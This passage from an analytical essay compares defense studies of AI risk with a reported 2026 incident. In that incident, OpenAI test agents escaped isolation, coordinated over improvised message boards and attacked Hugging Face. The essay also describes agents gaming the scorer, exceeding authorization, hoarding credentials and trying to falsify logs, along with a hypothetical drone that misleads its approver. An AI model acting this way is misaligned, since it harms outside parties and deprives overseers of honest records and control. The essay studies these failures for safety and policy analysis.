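Geist and Lohn also had good reasons to say little about superintelligence. They were looking ahead only to 2040, and by their account most AI experts in 2017 saw superintelligence as neither imminent nor inevitable. Their readers had cause to be wary of the subject, since films had shown computers starting nuclear wars since at least *Colossus* in 1970. Geist and Lohn were careful to say that their experts dismissed "the Hollywood nightmare of malevolent AIs". A long discussion of superintelligence might have led officials to ignore the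 pages on missile launchers. Scharre had the same difficulty in 2016. He conceded that science fiction feeds people's fear of runaway robots, but argued that anyone who has used a computer has better reasons for that fear.

The appeal to expert opinion is the weakest of these reasons. Geist and Lohn themselves reported the usual reply, that superintelligence deserves attention even if it is unlikely, because the stakes are high. Nuclear planners should find that easy to accept, since they already prepare for a surprise attack that hardly anyone expects.

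Although the paper set superintelligence aside, Geist and Lohn kept a case they called "limited breakout", in which a program rewrites itself and improves very quickly until it reaches the limits of its hardware, while remaining worse than people at some things. They grouped this with gradual progress because both would lead to much the same world by 2040. But the two would look very different to a rival along the way. A country can respond to gradual progress with decoys, new submarines or negotiations, whereas it might learn of a sudden jump only afterward, from a spy who could be wrong. Grouping these cases probably hid more of the problem than leaving out superintelligence did.

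The Complacents argued that judging a nuclear crisis takes a great deal of general knowledge. If they were right, a very good AI adviser would need to be close to AGI, and nobody could study such an adviser while leaving AGI for later.

RAND has since taken up the question with Perry World House in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers on whether the greatest risks come from the uncertain period before AGI or from the race to build it, and whether AGI would change the nuclear balance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) describes a forum on AGI that policymakers attended at the US Capitol in September 2025. The forum's topics included the possibility of losing control of AGI.

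CNAS's approach has also changed. A commentary published by CNAS (2025) says nobody knows whether AGI is possible or whether people could control it, but that policymakers should take precautions anyway. Scharre was just as uncertain in his 2016 footnote ("if they could be built"), but took that uncertainty as a reason to leave the subject to others.

### What passed from AI safety research into defense writing

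Arnold and Toner borrow from AI safety researchers. They credit DeepMind's safety team for the three types of failure they use, and quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compared AI to a genie: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." Some of the researchers' other ideas hardly appear in their brief or in Geist and Lohn's paper.

| Idea from AI safety research | How far it got |
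|---|---|
| Failure on unfamiliar or hostile inputs | Central to both works, and close to Scharre's brittleness |
| Misspecified goals | A main theme of the CSET brief |
| Opacity | Another main theme of the CSET brief, and a concern of Lewis's |
| Deceiving the people in charge | A passing example in the CSET brief, of a robot that tricked its human monitor |
| Resisting correction | A sentence in the CSET brief, and the Subversionists' remark about superintelligence |
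| Seeking access or influence because it helps with almost any goal | Absent from both works |

The ideas about general AI risk that the analyses adopted most readily resemble problems that armed forces already know. Enemies have long used decoys, subordinates sometimes follow orders too literally, and officers have long used weapons that nobody could test under every condition. The closest military equivalent of a deceptive machine is a disloyal soldier, but few people in 2021 thought of software that way. The evidence also came mostly from laboratory experiments and games, which may not have persuaded weapons buyers.

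The analyses' omission of deception matters because many of the institutes' safeguards depend on honest information. Suppose the designers of Scharre's drone that asks for approval had trained it to get as many approvals as possible, and it had learned to choose the camera angle that made a vehicle look most like a tank. The controller would approve more bad attacks and feel more confident about each one. This could happen without superintelligence or a goal beyond getting approvals.

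The same problem affects one of the more ambitious ideas from RAND's workshops. Some participants in Arlington suggested that an AI system could serve as the arms control regime, checking compliance and ruling on violations without human input. Every nuclear power would then have to know that the system was pursuing the treaty's purpose and not just producing reports that satisfied its inspectors.

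Open Philanthropy's interest in advanced AI does not seem to explain the borrowed ideas. The two studies that mention AGI or superintelligence had other backers, and Arnold and Toner, whose institute Open Philanthropy funded, mentioned neither concept.

The money may still have had an effect. A funder worried about advanced AI could reasonably support research on today's systems, whose flaws might reappear in stronger ones. CSET's leaders also knew what officials would read. In the intelligence agencies, where Matheny had worked, a paper on faulty image recognition would have been easier to use than one on superintelligence. The brief's notes and acknowledgments are better evidence of where its ideas came from, and they mostly point to researchers.

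### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran them on isolated virtual computers, with fewer safeguards than its products have, as agents, which are programs that work through long tasks by themselves. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

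The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents soon found a way to produce the expected answers without doing the work, but they thought the automatic scorer would check their methods. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't check methods, so the attack didn't help them.

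Some of the agents recognized that they were exceeding their task. "This is arguably unauthorized," one wrote in its reasoning, before weighing that against its goal. Another paused because it thought it shouldn't run code on Hugging Face's systems. A different agent then gave the go-ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI was slow to notice that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. The attack began on 11 July, Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its agents on 20 July. In Scharre's terms, more than a week passed between failure and correction. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) treats this delay as one of the main findings. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using an improvised message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't understand what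 was going on.

### How well the studies anticipated it

Arnold and Toner came closest to anticipating the cause of the July harm. The agents were pursuing a score in a way their designers hadn't intended, a problem OpenAI illustrates with the same boat-racing game that CSET used in 2021. Arnold and Toner hoped that testing would catch most failures of this kind before they reached the real world, but the harm in July came from a test.

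Scharre had worried that many copies of a weapon would make the same mistake at once. Most of these agents ran on the same model, but they divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Together they did things that none could have done alone, though they also got in one another's way. This is closer to what Danzig called emergent effects. As he had also warned, an accident in one organization harmed another.

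The incident also included small examples of ideas that were mostly missing from defense writing. Some agents collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group, whether or not these helped with their task. Others tried to falsify records of their actions. METR found false entries, all of them small trials, in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its monitors relied on.

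The evidence that the agents tried to deceive people is weaker. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says they were trying to fool automatic graders and showed little sign of trying to thwart human reviewers. Greenblatt (2026), who worked on METR's inquiry and summarized it under the same title, also found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They also did not clearly resist correction. They built a new message board after OpenAI wiped an earlier one, but OpenAI had wiped it by accident while repairing a server.

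Both accounts have limits. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI tools it calls "often-unreliable" to read the transcripts, and didn't examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it disclosed any important omissions.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and an outlier that required impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages from other agents. OpenAI also found that agents' tendency to compromise its systems could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal setup and instructions.

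That is a big improvement, but it may not be enough when there are many agents. Suppose one agent in ten would break out under test conditions and one in 1,000 under normal conditions. In a group of 10,000 under normal conditions, about ten would still break out, and each could share its method with the rest. In July, a single agent set up the board that hundreds of others used.

### What it says about military systems

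The incident can't be used to estimate how often a drone will attack the wrong truck. The agents had no weapons and no enemy, and OpenAI had told them to break into software, so attacking Hugging Face was an extension of their assignment. A patrol boat that can only steer and identify ships couldn't do anything similar. The agents weren't superintelligent either, since they spent days trying to satisfy a check that didn't exist.

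It is much more relevant to military software for cyber operations, which would have similar capabilities and a similar task. A commander could give such software a list of permitted targets, and July's events suggest that it might interpret the list correctly and still attack targets that aren't on it. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons didn't cover cyber operations.

The delay may be the most worrying part for a government. Hugging Face knew it was under attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. If a military's agents escaped from a test and broke into a rival's command network during a crisis, the rival would see a skilled, coordinated attack coming from that military's computers. The rival could ask about it over the hotline that Horowitz and Scharre suggested for incidents involving autonomous systems. The military's officials might honestly say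 that they had ordered no attack, and they might not know for another week that their own software had carried one out.
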